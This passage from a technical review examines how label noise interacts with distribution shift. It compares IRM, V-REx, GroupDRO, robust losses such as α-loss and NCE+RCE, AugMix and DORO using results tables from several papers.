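Domain-generalisation algorithms use training data from several known environments, such as different cameras, to discourage features that work in only some of them. Qiao and Low show that some of these algorithms also resist label noise. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty unless the same final layer is optimal in every environment. In a simplified calculation with one example and a strong penalty (λ = 100), the penalty reverses the gradient while the network gives the recorded label a probability between just over 0.5 and about 0.78, which makes it harder for the network to become confident in that label. V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments. If memorisation lowers the loss in one environment below the average, a strong penalty pushes that loss back up. GroupDRO minimises the loss in the environment where it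 is highest and has no such penalty, but it tends to memorise more slowly at first.

Qiao and Low tested these algorithms on coloured MNIST with colours that matched the label for 85% of the training digits and 10% of the test digits. The last column shows the share of wrong training labels that the network reproduced.

| Algorithm | OOD accuracy, no noise | OOD accuracy, 10% noise | OOD accuracy, 25% noise | Wrong labels fitted, 25% noise |
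|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1% | 77.8% | 39.5% | 74.5% |
| GroupDRO | 97.3% | 84.5% | 48.3% | 54.5% |
| V-REx | 96.7% | 84.1% | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| IRM | 96.8% | 86.5% | 73.2% | 26.8% |

The algorithms that fitted fewer wrong labels did better on the shifted digits. But the results at 25% noise may have another explanation. If the colours follow the recorded labels, as in Sanyal and colleagues' version, colour predicts 85% of the training labels and shape only 75%. Even a network that memorised nothing would then favour colour, and so would one trained with a noise-tolerant loss. At 10% noise, shape predicts 90% of the labels, more than colour does, so the fall from 97.1% to 77.8% is better evidence for the theory.

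### Results on real data

Qiao and Low used Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments as real data with changing group proportions. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men are the rare group. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions Black identity. In the standard versions, every algorithm had access to the groups during training. In the versions marked "+", the algorithms had access only to two mixed environments, one with twice as many minority examples as the other. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

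| Data set | ERM, no noise | ERM, 10% noise | ERM, 25% noise | IRM, 10% noise | V-REx, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 61.4% | 48.8% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| CelebA | 88.1% | 63.1% | 50.2% | 59.3% or 61.7% | 60.2% |
| CelebA+ | 71.7% | 65.4% | 55.0% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| CivilComments | 89.8% | 67.9% | 55.4% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
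| CivilComments+ | 69.2% | 59.8% | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.7% |

With 10% label noise, IRM did worse than ERM on all six data sets, while V-REx did better than ERM on three and worse on the other three. The paper gives two figures for IRM on CelebA.

Label noise sharply reduced worst-group accuracy, but spurious features cannot explain the whole drop. On Waterbirds, ERM's average accuracy also fell, from 91.9% to 63.6% with 10% noise and to 50.3% with 25%. A classifier that relied only on the background would misclassify birds on unusual backgrounds, so its worst-group accuracy would be near zero. With 25% noise, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 48.8%, close to its average, so it was near chance on every group. This version of ERM also sampled equally from all four groups, so the background did not predict the label within a typical batch.

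Qiao and Low also used four image collections, each with four domains, training on three domains at a time and testing on the fourth. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles, and TerraIncognita contains pictures from wildlife cameras at four locations. Each cell in the table gives the average OOD accuracy with 10% and 25% noise. Mixup, the last algorithm listed, trains on blends of two images and their labels.

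| Data set | ERM | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.0%, 74.5% | 80.4%, 71.0% | 81.4%, 73.5% | 82.4%, 74.7% | 83.6%, 75.2% |
| VLCS | 75.0%, 71.9% | 74.6%, 70.3% | 75.0%, 71.8% | 75.1%, 71.2% | 75.5%, 71.9% |
| OfficeHome | 62.2%, 54.9% | 61.2%, 53.9% | 60.6%, 53.0% | 61.3%, 54.1% | 63.9%, 57.5% |
| TerraIncognita | 52.1%, 48.5% | 48.3%, 44.4% | 48.3%, 48.9% | 51.8%, 50.6% | 53.2%, 51.3% |

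IRM did worse than ERM in all eight comparisons, and V-REx did better than ERM in only one. Mixup was best or tied for best in every case, although on coloured MNIST with 25% noise it fitted 77.7% of the wrong labels, more than ERM did. Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that noise robustness improves performance on real data.

Later experiments gave largely similar results. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, Lu and Wang (2025) flipped 25% of the training labels. On PACS, average out-of-distribution accuracy was 76.7% for ERM, 77.1% for IRM and 77.5% for V-REx. On OfficeHome, it was 60.7% for ERM, 57.6% for IRM and 59.8% for V-REx. On photographs of skin lesions, with patients' age groups as the domains, ERM was slightly more accurate than IRM and V-REx.

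### Pretraining and early stopping

Qiao and Low's main explanation is that networks memorise less in realistic training. A network pretrained on ImageNet already has useful features, so it learns the task in fewer steps, and early stopping then selects a version from before most of the memorisation. On Waterbirds+ with 25% noise, ERM fitted 35.1% of the wrong labels, compared with 74.5% on coloured MNIST, where the network started from random weights and trained to the end. The 35.1% overstates memorisation because it includes ordinary mistakes. With two classes, a network that misclassifies a mislabelled image always reproduces the wrong label, whether or not it memorised it.

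On the same data, IRM fitted 38.7% of the wrong labels and V-REx 37.8%, so the algorithms that had resisted noise on coloured digits had no such advantage here. Their failure to beat ERM is evidence against using them for this purpose, but it leaves largely open whether a method that did reduce memorisation would help.

Qiao and Low suggest two further reasons. A spurious feature in real data may be no easier to learn than the signal. In CelebA, for example, a person's gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair. The training environments may also be too similar for the algorithms to identify the spurious feature. Its agreement with the label differed by less than 2 percentage points between environments in both Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, compared with 10 points in coloured MNIST.

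Pretraining does not remove the problem if training continues for long enough. The satellite networks were pretrained, and many still fitted all the noise. When Lu and Wang trained a network on PACS with 25% of the labels flipped, it fitted more and more wrong labels. Its out-of-distribution accuracy gradually fell while its in-distribution accuracy stayed the same, so in-distribution validation data would not have shown when to stop.

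### Would a robust loss help?

Neither Sanyal and colleagues nor Qiao and Low tested a robust loss. Their results suggest that memorising less can help on shifted data, but it is an inference that a robust loss would help. Sanyal and colleagues leave the effect of methods that limit memorisation to future work.

The example with 1,000 training examples shows why the inference is uncertain. Suppose a network trained with absolute error memorises nothing and is fully confident. At 25% noise, its average loss is 0.250 if it uses the signal and 0.255 if it uses the spurious feature. The signal's lower loss is consistent with the theory of symmetric losses, but the difference comes entirely from the ten exceptions. A network that has learned the spurious feature first gives the correct labels of those exceptions a low probability, so a robust loss gives them little weight.

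Memorising correct labels can do harm too. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue that a network may learn a spurious feature for most examples and memorise the exceptions. They argue that the training loss is then near zero, so further training does not push the network to learn the signal. They propose adjusting the logits during training, using predictions on held-out examples to detect memorisation. A robust loss could stop the network from memorising the exceptions, but that alone would not make it learn the signal from them.

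Memorisation can also be harmless or useful. According to Du and colleagues, memorised noise often leaves accuracy on new clean inputs intact, whereas spurious correlations can greatly reduce accuracy on shifted data. Their language model memorised false sums by slightly shifting the activity of existing neurons, without creating new patterns of activity. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves in a simplified model that memorising rare features can help with new combinations of them. The proof extends to noisy labels under a stronger assumption about how quickly feature frequencies fall.

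The closest test of the inference in these experiments is in *Noise-Aware Generalization* (Wang, Liu and Plummer, 2025), which applies methods designed for noisy labels to data from several domains. ELR discourages the network from moving away from its early predictions, while UNICON, DISC and PLM relabel suspect examples or reduce their influence. The table compares these methods with ERM on VLCS and on CHAMMI-CP, a set of microscope images of cells. Both data sets have natural label noise.

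| Method | VLCS, ID | VLCS, OOD | CHAMMI-CP, ID | CHAMMI-CP, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5% | 84.6% | 77.1% | 42.5% |
| ELR | 90.3% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 43.6% |
| UNICON | 89.9% | 84.0% | 76.7% | 42.0% |
| DISC | 88.7% | 82.5% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| PLM | 87.9% | 82.6% | 70.5% | 44.4% |
| DL4ND | 90.5% | 86.8% | 74.6% | 46.0% |

ELR, UNICON and DISC raised in-distribution accuracy on VLCS but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, probably because correctly labelled examples from a difficult domain have high losses, just as mislabelled examples do. Wang and colleagues found that UNICON took most of the VLCS images it classed as clean from one source, LabelMe, and treated most images from another, SUN09, as noise. Yet they counted about 60% of LabelMe images as noisy, compared with 43% of SUN09 images. Most of these noisy images show several objects but have only one label. A loss that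 gives less weight to badly fitted examples could also downweight correct examples from a difficult domain.

The paper's own method, DL4ND, tries to avoid this problem. After a short period of ordinary training, it averages the features of low-loss examples for each combination of class and domain. It then gives each high-loss example the label of the closest average from a different domain. An animal mislabelled as a lion may have similar colours to lions in photographs, but it is less likely to resemble lions in sketches as well. Of the five methods, only DL4ND beat ERM on OOD accuracy in both data sets.

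Wang and colleagues also found no sign that noise harms accuracy more on new domains than on familiar ones. When they swapped 40% of the OfficeHome labels between similar classes, ERM's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 57.8% on familiar domains and from 65.6% to 46.6% on new ones, a relative loss of slightly more than a quarter in each case. On TerraIncognita, the relative loss was larger on familiar domains. These results are compatible with the satellite experiment, which compared different networks at the same noise rate. Correcting the labels with DL4ND raised OfficeHome accuracy at 40% noise to 68.4% on familiar domains and 54.1% on new ones.

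## Robust losses tested on corrupted images

Otstot and colleagues tested robust losses on shifted images. They trained networks on clean or noisy labels and measured the networks' errors on images corrupted in 15 ways. When many labels were wrong, robust losses greatly reduced errors on the corrupted images. However, corruption lowered the accuracy of networks trained with robust losses about as much as it did for networks trained with cross-entropy that were equally accurate on undamaged images.

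### Four losses, with and without AugMix

Otstot and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They trained each network for 100 epochs and averaged the results of three runs. Their mean corruption error is the average of the error rates on the 15 kinds of corruption, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich first divide by AlexNet's error rates.

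They compared cross-entropy with three other losses:

- Focal loss shifts emphasis towards badly fitted examples, but Otstot and colleagues count it as robust because it had beaten cross-entropy on noisy labels in earlier experiments.
- NCE+RCE is the active-passive combination of normalised and reverse cross-entropy.
- α-loss is the same as generalized cross-entropy with q = 1 − 1/α when α is above 1. The best value on CIFAR-10 without augmentation was α = 3, or q = 0.67.

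They trained with each loss alone and with AugMix, a data augmentation method. AugMix makes two altered versions of every training image. For each version, it applies up to three random chains of operations, such as rotating the image or inverting its bright pixels, and blends the results with the original. The network makes predictions for the original and both altered versions. The training loss is the chosen loss on the original image plus 12 times a consistency term, which measures how far the three predictions are from their average. This term is zero when the predictions are identical, and it does not use the label.

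The table gives the mean corruption error on CIFAR-10 after training with symmetric label noise.

| Training method | Clean labels | 10% noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.6% | 35.8% | 40.5% | 50.9% |
| Focal loss | 33.8% | 32.6% | 38.0% | 50.5% |
| NCE+RCE | 30.0% | 30.4% | 31.8% | 36.0% |
| α-loss | 28.4% | 29.3% | 30.2% | 35.2% |
| Cross-entropy with AugMix | 12.6% | 15.1% | 18.0% | 26.5% |
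| Focal loss with AugMix | 13.8% | 12.6% | 13.9% | 23.2% |
| NCE+RCE with AugMix | 13.2% | 13.7% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| α-loss with AugMix | 12.6% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 15.1% |

With clean labels and no augmentation, every alternative to cross-entropy did worse on the corrupted images. With 40% label noise, α-loss reduced the error by 16 points and AugMix by 24. Together they reduced it by 36 points to 15.1%, compared with 27.6% for cross-entropy with clean labels and no augmentation. Changing the loss adds almost no computation, while AugMix raised the training time from 3–4 hours to 8–10.

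AugMix also reduced the harm that wrong training labels did to accuracy on ordinary test images. With cross-entropy and 40% label noise, it lowered the test error from 28.2% to 18.3%. The consistency term probably helps by discouraging the network from relying on the incidental details it needs to memorise wrong labels.

### Lower errors but a similar gap

Accuracy on corrupted images can improve because the network becomes more accurate in general or because it loses less accuracy when an image is damaged. The paper's appendix gives the errors on ordinary test images, so readers can separate the two effects.

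Without AugMix, the gap between the corrupted and ordinary test errors on CIFAR-10 was between 22 and 25 points for every loss and every rate of symmetric noise. With 40% noise, the gap was 22.7 points for cross-entropy and 23.8 for α-loss. α-loss lowered both errors by about the same amount.

But the gap alone can be misleading, because an inaccurate network has fewer correct predictions to lose. On CIFAR-100, the gap for cross-entropy shrank from 29.2 points with clean labels to 22.5 with 40% noise, even though the network was much less accurate on both kinds of image. α-loss did not make the network more fragile, although its gap with 40% noise was larger than cross-entropy's, at 26.6 points.

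A fairer measure is effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. It is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy predicted from its ID accuracy. The prediction comes from a set of baseline models, whose ID and OOD accuracies often follow a straight line after conversion to log-odds, log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)) (*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, 2023). A model above the line has higher OOD accuracy than its ID accuracy predicts. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), two CLIP models, which learned from images paired with text, were well above the line on every natural ImageNet shift tested.

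The five cross-entropy results on CIFAR-10 without AugMix, one for each noise rate from 0% to 40%, can serve as a small baseline. They lie close to the line

log-odds of corrupted accuracy = 0.513 × log-odds of ordinary accuracy − 0.490.

With 40% symmetric noise, α-loss gave 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images, or log-odds of 2.05. The line predicts log-odds of 0.56 on corrupted images, or 63.7% accuracy. The measured accuracy was 64.8%, so the effective robustness was 1.1 points. The table gives the same calculation for every method at this noise level.

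| Training method | Ordinary test error | Gap to corrupted error | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 28.2% | 22.7 points | −0.7 points |
| Focal loss | 26.7% | 23.7 points | −1.1 points |
| NCE+RCE | 12.1% | 23.9 points | 1.2 points |
| α-loss | 11.4% | 23.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Cross-entropy with AugMix | 18.3% | 8.1 points | 16.7 points |
| Focal loss with AugMix | 15.1% | 8.1 points | 17.1 points |
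| NCE+RCE with AugMix | 8.8% | 6.3 points | 17.8 points |
| α-loss with AugMix | 8.4% | 6.7 points | 17.3 points |

α-loss improved on cross-entropy by 15.8 points here, about 14 of which the line predicts from its better ordinary accuracy. Without AugMix, the effective robustness of α-loss and NCE+RCE never exceeded about 2 points at any of the five noise rates. AugMix gave between 13 and 19 points, whichever loss it was used with.

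The baseline has few networks, and they differ only in noise rate and random seed, so the smallest values mean little. Two sets of cross-entropy runs with clean labels and no augmentation had corruption errors of 27.6% and 26.8%, a difference almost as large as the advantage of α-loss. A direct comparison on CIFAR-100 leads to the same conclusion without a fitted line. Cross-entropy with 10% noise had an error of 32.0% on ordinary images and 60.2% on corrupted ones, while α-loss with 40% noise had errors of 33.6% and 60.2%.

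Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method produces. Robust losses have high relative robustness when many labels are wrong, and that may be all a practitioner needs. But their effective robustness is low, so they can't replace a method designed to handle distribution shift.

### Human and class-conditional errors

The robust losses also helped with human label errors. The next table gives the mean corruption error after training on three versions of CIFAR-10N and on CIFAR-100N.

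| Training method | Majority vote (9% wrong) | One worker (17% wrong) | Hard version (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32.2% | 37.6% | 49.3% | 67.7% |
| Focal loss | 29.9% | 34.8% | 48.1% | 66.1% |
| NCE+RCE | 30.2% | 31.1% | 38.1% | 62.8% |
| α-loss | 29.2% | 30.7% | 39.9% | 63.1% |
| Cross-entropy with AugMix | 15.4% | 18.6% | 29.7% | 52.5% |
| Focal loss with AugMix | 13.3% | 13.8% | 24.3% | 49.5% |
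| NCE+RCE with AugMix | 13.7% | 14.2% | 18.1% | 48.9% |
| α-loss with AugMix | 13.1% | 14.1% | 21.3% | 48.8% |

As in tests on ordinary images, robust losses helped less with human labeling errors than with symmetric noise, especially on CIFAR-100. On that dataset, α-loss reduced the corruption error by 12.5 points with 40% symmetric noise and by 4.6 points with human errors at about the same rate.

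Better ordinary accuracy again explains most of the gain. Training with NCE+RCE on the hard version of CIFAR-10N gave an error of 17.1% on ordinary images and 38.1% on corrupted ones. Training with cross-entropy on one worker's labels, which contain fewer than half as many mistakes, gave errors of 16.1% and 37.6%.

Class-conditional noise gave a less favourable result on CIFAR-10. Otstot and colleagues relabelled some trucks as automobiles, birds as aeroplanes and deer as horses, and swapped some cats and dogs. The nominal rate of 40% applied to only five of the ten classes, so 20% of all labels were wrong. Without AugMix, α-loss had a slightly lower ordinary error than cross-entropy (19.3% against 20.7%) but a slightly higher corruption error (39.1% against 38.4%). NCE+RCE had an ordinary error of 15.6%, almost the same as cross-entropy at a nominal rate of 30%, but its corruption error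 was 1.6 points higher than cross-entropy's at that rate. Both losses therefore had slightly negative effective robustness relative to cross-entropy with the same kind of noise.

Otstot and colleagues conclude that combining AugMix with a robust loss works best, but that no single loss is best everywhere. The first conclusion holds for the three alternatives to cross-entropy on average, but not for each one. With AugMix and clean CIFAR-100 labels, for example, NCE+RCE had a corruption error of 41.5%, compared with 37.8% for cross-entropy. Otstot and colleagues suggest α-loss when the user has probably overestimated the noise and NCE+RCE when the user has underestimated it. This advice is based mainly on which loss did best on each version of CIFAR-10N.

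### How far the results generalise

The choice of parameters favoured the alternatives to cross-entropy. Otstot and colleagues tuned the loss parameters at 20% symmetric noise and chose the values with the lowest mean corruption error, which requires labelled images from the shifted distribution that a practitioner would rarely have. Cross-entropy had no loss parameter to tune, and all the losses shared one weight decay on the CIFAR data. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned weight decay for each loss on ordinary images, the advantage of robust losses shrank substantially.

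Tuning at one noise level was also a fair test of whether a setting carries over to other kinds and rates of noise. The settings for α-loss and NCE+RCE mostly carried over, but the one for focal loss did so less well. On CIFAR-10 without AugMix, focal loss had a higher corruption error with clean labels than with 10% noise.

The benefit was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are larger and more varied than CIFAR's. With 40% symmetric noise and no AugMix, the corruption error was 65.3% for cross-entropy, 61.6% for α-loss and 61.5% for NCE+RCE. With 20% noise, the error was about a percentage point higher for NCE+RCE than for cross-entropy. The appendix gives ordinary test errors only for the CIFAR data, so effective robustness on Tiny ImageNet is unknown.

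Blur, fog and pixelation added by a program are also a narrow kind of shift, because they change an image's appearance but not the mix of classes, the objects or their framing. Taori and colleagues found that most methods for improving robustness did not help with one natural shift, the small changes between neighbouring frames of a video. AugMix's large advantage on corrupted images and the losses' small effective robustness may therefore not extend to natural shifts.

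### From web photographs to ImageNet

The closest thing to a natural-shift test of robust losses uses WebVision, whose training images come from Flickr and Google searches. About 20% of its labels are wrong. Researchers often train on 50 of its classes, then test on WebVision's validation images and on ImageNet images of the same classes. Because ImageNet is a new source of images, the two scores give an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution accuracy, although researchers usually treat ImageNet as a second benchmark.

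Two papers report results on corrupted images for several losses. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2021) uses a bounded loss (JS) that behaves like cross-entropy at one extreme of its parameter and like absolute error at the other. Its generalized version (GJS) also rewards consistent predictions for two altered versions of an image, much as AugMix does. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) adds a modified squared error to normalised cross-entropy. The modified error sets the target for p, the predicted probability of the recorded label, to a value such as 30 instead of 1. Since p cannot exceed 1, the loss is then nearly linear in p, like absolute error.

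| Paper | Loss | WebVision accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Englesson and Azizpour | Cross-entropy | 70.7% | 67.3% | 3.4 points |
| Englesson and Azizpour | JS | 74.6% | 70.4% | 4.2 points |
| Englesson and Azizpour | GJS | 78.0% | 74.3% | 3.7 points |
| *Joint Asymmetric Loss* | Cross-entropy | 66.3% | 60.7% | 5.6 points |
| *Joint Asymmetric Loss* | Generalized cross-entropy | 61.8% | 60.3% | 1.5 points |
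| *Joint Asymmetric Loss* | Symmetric cross-entropy | 65.2% | 61.0% | 4.2 points |
| *Joint Asymmetric Loss* | NCE+RCE | 67.0% | 64.0% | 3.0 points |
| *Joint Asymmetric Loss* | Active negative | 67.4% | 65.6% | 1.8 points |
| *Joint Asymmetric Loss* | Joint asymmetric | 69.8% | 66.6% | 3.2 points |

In Englesson and Azizpour's results, the robust losses raised accuracy on both WebVision and ImageNet without narrowing the gap between them, as on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In the 2025 results, every robust loss narrowed the gap. The joint asymmetric loss gained 3.6 points on WebVision and 6.0 on ImageNet. The narrowing could reflect a real advantage under a natural shift, but the evidence is weak. Each test set has only 50 images per class, or 2,500 in total, so a single accuracy has a standard error of about one point from the choice of images alone. The 2025 paper reports no variation between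 runs for this experiment, whereas Englesson and Azizpour averaged five runs. Generalized cross-entropy had the smallest gap only because it scored 4.4 points below cross-entropy on WebVision, and it did no better than cross-entropy on ImageNet.

The best result in the table also depends on more than a bounded loss. GJS reached 74.3% validation accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise. Without the consistency term, its accuracy fell to 68.7%, below the 71.0% of the simpler JS. As with AugMix, much of the benefit came from making predictions agree across altered versions of the same image.

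### Missing tests on natural shifts

Otstot and colleagues suggested testing on WILDS next, but there appear to be no published results for these losses on its hospital, wildlife or satellite data. Papers on new robust losses still mostly use ordinary test images. Hu and Ma, for example, use the CIFAR data sets, human-labelled versions of them, and Clothing1M.

Wang and colleagues' experiments on new domains show that combining a method for noise with one for shifts can help on natural data too, although the noise-handling methods they tested are not bounded losses. On VLCS, SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, had an OOD accuracy of 86.2%. Adding ELR raised this to 87.9%, even though ELR alone did worse than ERM. But adding UNICON to a combination of SWAD and SAGM, another domain-generalisation method, lowered OOD accuracy from 87.7% to 82.8%.

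## Why a robust loss can ignore rare but correct examples

UNICON probably lowered accuracy on new domains because it treated difficult but correctly labelled photographs as noise. Robust losses have the same weakness. If a loss depends only on p, the probability the network gives to the recorded label, two examples with the same p get the same gradient weight, even if one is mislabelled and the other is a correctly labelled picture of something rare.

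### Equal p, equal weight

Suppose a training set contains 900 easy examples with p = 0.9, 50 mislabelled examples with p = 0.05, and 50 correctly labelled examples from a rare group, also with p = 0.05. Under cross-entropy, the easy examples have a total gradient weight of 900 × 0.1 = 90, and the mislabelled and rare groups have 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 each. The rare group's share of the total is 47.5/185, or about 26%. Under absolute error, the totals are 81, 2.4 and 2.4, so the rare group's share is about 3%.

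| Loss | Easy examples | Mislabelled examples | Rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Absolute error | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Piecewise-zero loss, cutoff 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every loss in the table gives the rare group the same share as the wrong labels, and no other function of p could separate the two groups. Blurry loss with γ = 0.7 would even train the network away from the rare group's correct labels, because their p is below the loss's turning point of 0.24.

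The shares account for the size of each example's gradient but not its direction. If the 50 rare examples resemble one another, their gradients mostly point the same way, as those of correctly labelled examples usually do, so the group can have more than 3% of the influence. However, human labelling errors often follow a pattern, so their gradients may point the same way too.

Distinguishing mislabelled examples from rare but correct ones requires information about other examples. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, describes one way to do this. Both kinds have high self-influence, meaning that training on an example strongly changes the model's prediction for it. But a useful rare example also improves the prediction for at least one test example.

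### Why memorising rare examples can be necessary

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that rare examples together often make up a large part of the data. If so, ignoring them can considerably reduce a model's accuracy. He models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so many of the rare ones appear only once in a training set.

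If a subpopulation has only one example in the training set, a network may be unable to infer its label from the rest of the data and has to memorise it. This noticeably improves accuracy if the subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, because similar examples will probably appear in the test data. Memorising the label barely helps if the subpopulation is far rarer. The learner can't tell these cases apart from one example, so it can only get the benefit by memorising the unhelpful examples too.

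Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of single examples that it fails to fit. Here

τ₁ = E[a²(1 − a)^(n−1)] / E[a(1 − a)^(n−1)],

where a is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. Since a(1 − a)^(n−1) is proportional to the probability of appearing exactly once, τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that do so.

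In his numerical example, there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulations, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the learner's error, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%.

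The argument extends to wrong labels. If the recorded label of a single example is more likely to be right than any other label, by a margin κ, the harm from not fitting it is multiplied by κ. With ten classes, 40% symmetric noise and no other evidence, the recorded label has a probability of 0.6 and each alternative 0.044, a margin of 0.56, so memorising still helps. But if a mislabelled picture of a cat is surrounded by a thousand correctly labelled ones, the network can infer the right label, and memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and possibly harmful. The best treatment therefore depends on how many similar examples there are, which p does not measure.

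As evidence, Feldman points to differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the model. In one earlier experiment, it reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, while the same networks trained without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Private training also adds random noise, so limited memorisation may not explain the whole difference. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical data sets, and that memorising errors may reduce accuracy when errors are common.

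### Contamination before training, shift after it

Distributionally robust optimisation does the opposite of a robust loss. One common version minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss on the worst-fitted share α of the training data. If a group makes up at least α of the data, its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR, so lowering the CVaR lowers the limit on that group's loss, even when group membership is unknown. In the example above, the worst-fitted 10% are the 50 rare and the 50 mislabelled examples, so setting α to 10% raises the share of the gradient weight to 50% for each of these two sets.

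Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the conflict by the order of events. In classical robust statistics, contamination happens before the statistician chooses a model. The statistician can try to undo it, and so looks for a plausible cleaned-up version of the data that a model fits well. In DRO, the shift happens after the choice, when nobody can correct it any more, so the model has to do well on the worst plausible data. If Q is a distribution close to the training data, the two problems are

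- robust statistics: min over θ of the min over Q of the average loss under Q;
- DRO: min over θ of the max over Q of the average loss under Q.

Robust classification losses fit this description closely. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, use one formula for both problems when Q may only reweight the training examples:

±τ log[(1/n) Σ exp(±ℓᵢ/τ)],

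where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and a smaller τ allows more unequal weights. The plus signs give DRO and the minus signs its optimistic counterpart. Substituting cross-entropy, ℓᵢ = −log pᵢ, into the optimistic version with τ = 1 gives minus the logarithm of the average p. Minimising that is the same as minimising the average of 1 − p, so absolute error is an optimistic reweighting of cross-entropy. Setting τ = 1/q gives generalized cross-entropy in the same way.

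Changing the signs to plus, with τ = 1, makes the gradient weight proportional to (1 − p)/p. The rare group and the wrong labels would then each have 47.5% of the total weight, and the 900 easy examples would have 5%.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, attribute the difficulty of removing wrong labels while keeping rare examples to missing assumptions. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) usually allows the true distribution to be anything, so an extreme value could always be genuine. Robust statistics assumes some structure. If the true data follow a normal distribution with a known spread, for example, a reading 100 standard deviations from the others is almost certainly an error. They prove that for a standard class of distributions with an unknown centre, adding this structure to DRO gives a confidence set no larger than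 one based on Huber's classical estimator. No comparably simple assumption is available for photographs.

### DORO: discard the worst, then train on the next worst

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) first showed how much outliers can harm DRO. They used COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years, and measured accuracy by race and sex. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy jumped around between epochs. They then trained a model normally, removed the 200 training examples it fitted worst, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but DRO got much worse again.

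The flipped labels are the clearer evidence, because the 1,000 removed examples may include many correct records of people whose behaviour was hard to predict. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't remove only outliers.

Their method, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), has two parameters: ε, the assumed share of outliers, and α, the assumed share of the smallest group. With CVaR, each training step works as follows:

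1. Draw a batch of n examples, compute their losses and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Set aside the εn examples with the highest losses.
3. Among the rest, find the threshold η that a share α of the losses exceeds. This η minimises (1/α)·mean(max(ℓ − η, 0)) + η.
4. Change the parameters by one gradient step that lowers the average loss of the examples above η.
5. Draw a new batch and start again. An example set aside in one step can return in a later one.

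*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this filtering as an "optimistic" layer added to DRO. The filtering works if outliers have higher losses than the rare group. If the 1,000 examples form one batch, with ε = 5% and α = 10%, but the wrong labels now have p = 0.02, DORO sets aside all 50 wrong labels and trains on the 95 examples with the next-highest losses, which are the 50 rare ones and 45 easy ones. The rare group then has 91% of the gradient weight. If the rare group has the lower p, DORO discards it and concentrates on the wrong labels. If both groups have the same p and ties are broken at random, DORO discards about half of each.

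The table gives worst-group accuracy on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. χ²-DRO is a version of DRO in which an example's weight grows gradually with its loss above a threshold.

| Data set | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DRO with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

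DORO raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, although the gain for χ²-DRO on CelebA is well within the margin of error. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points. Zhai and colleagues report that DORO also consistently improved average accuracy, but for χ²-DRO on CelebA, average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%.

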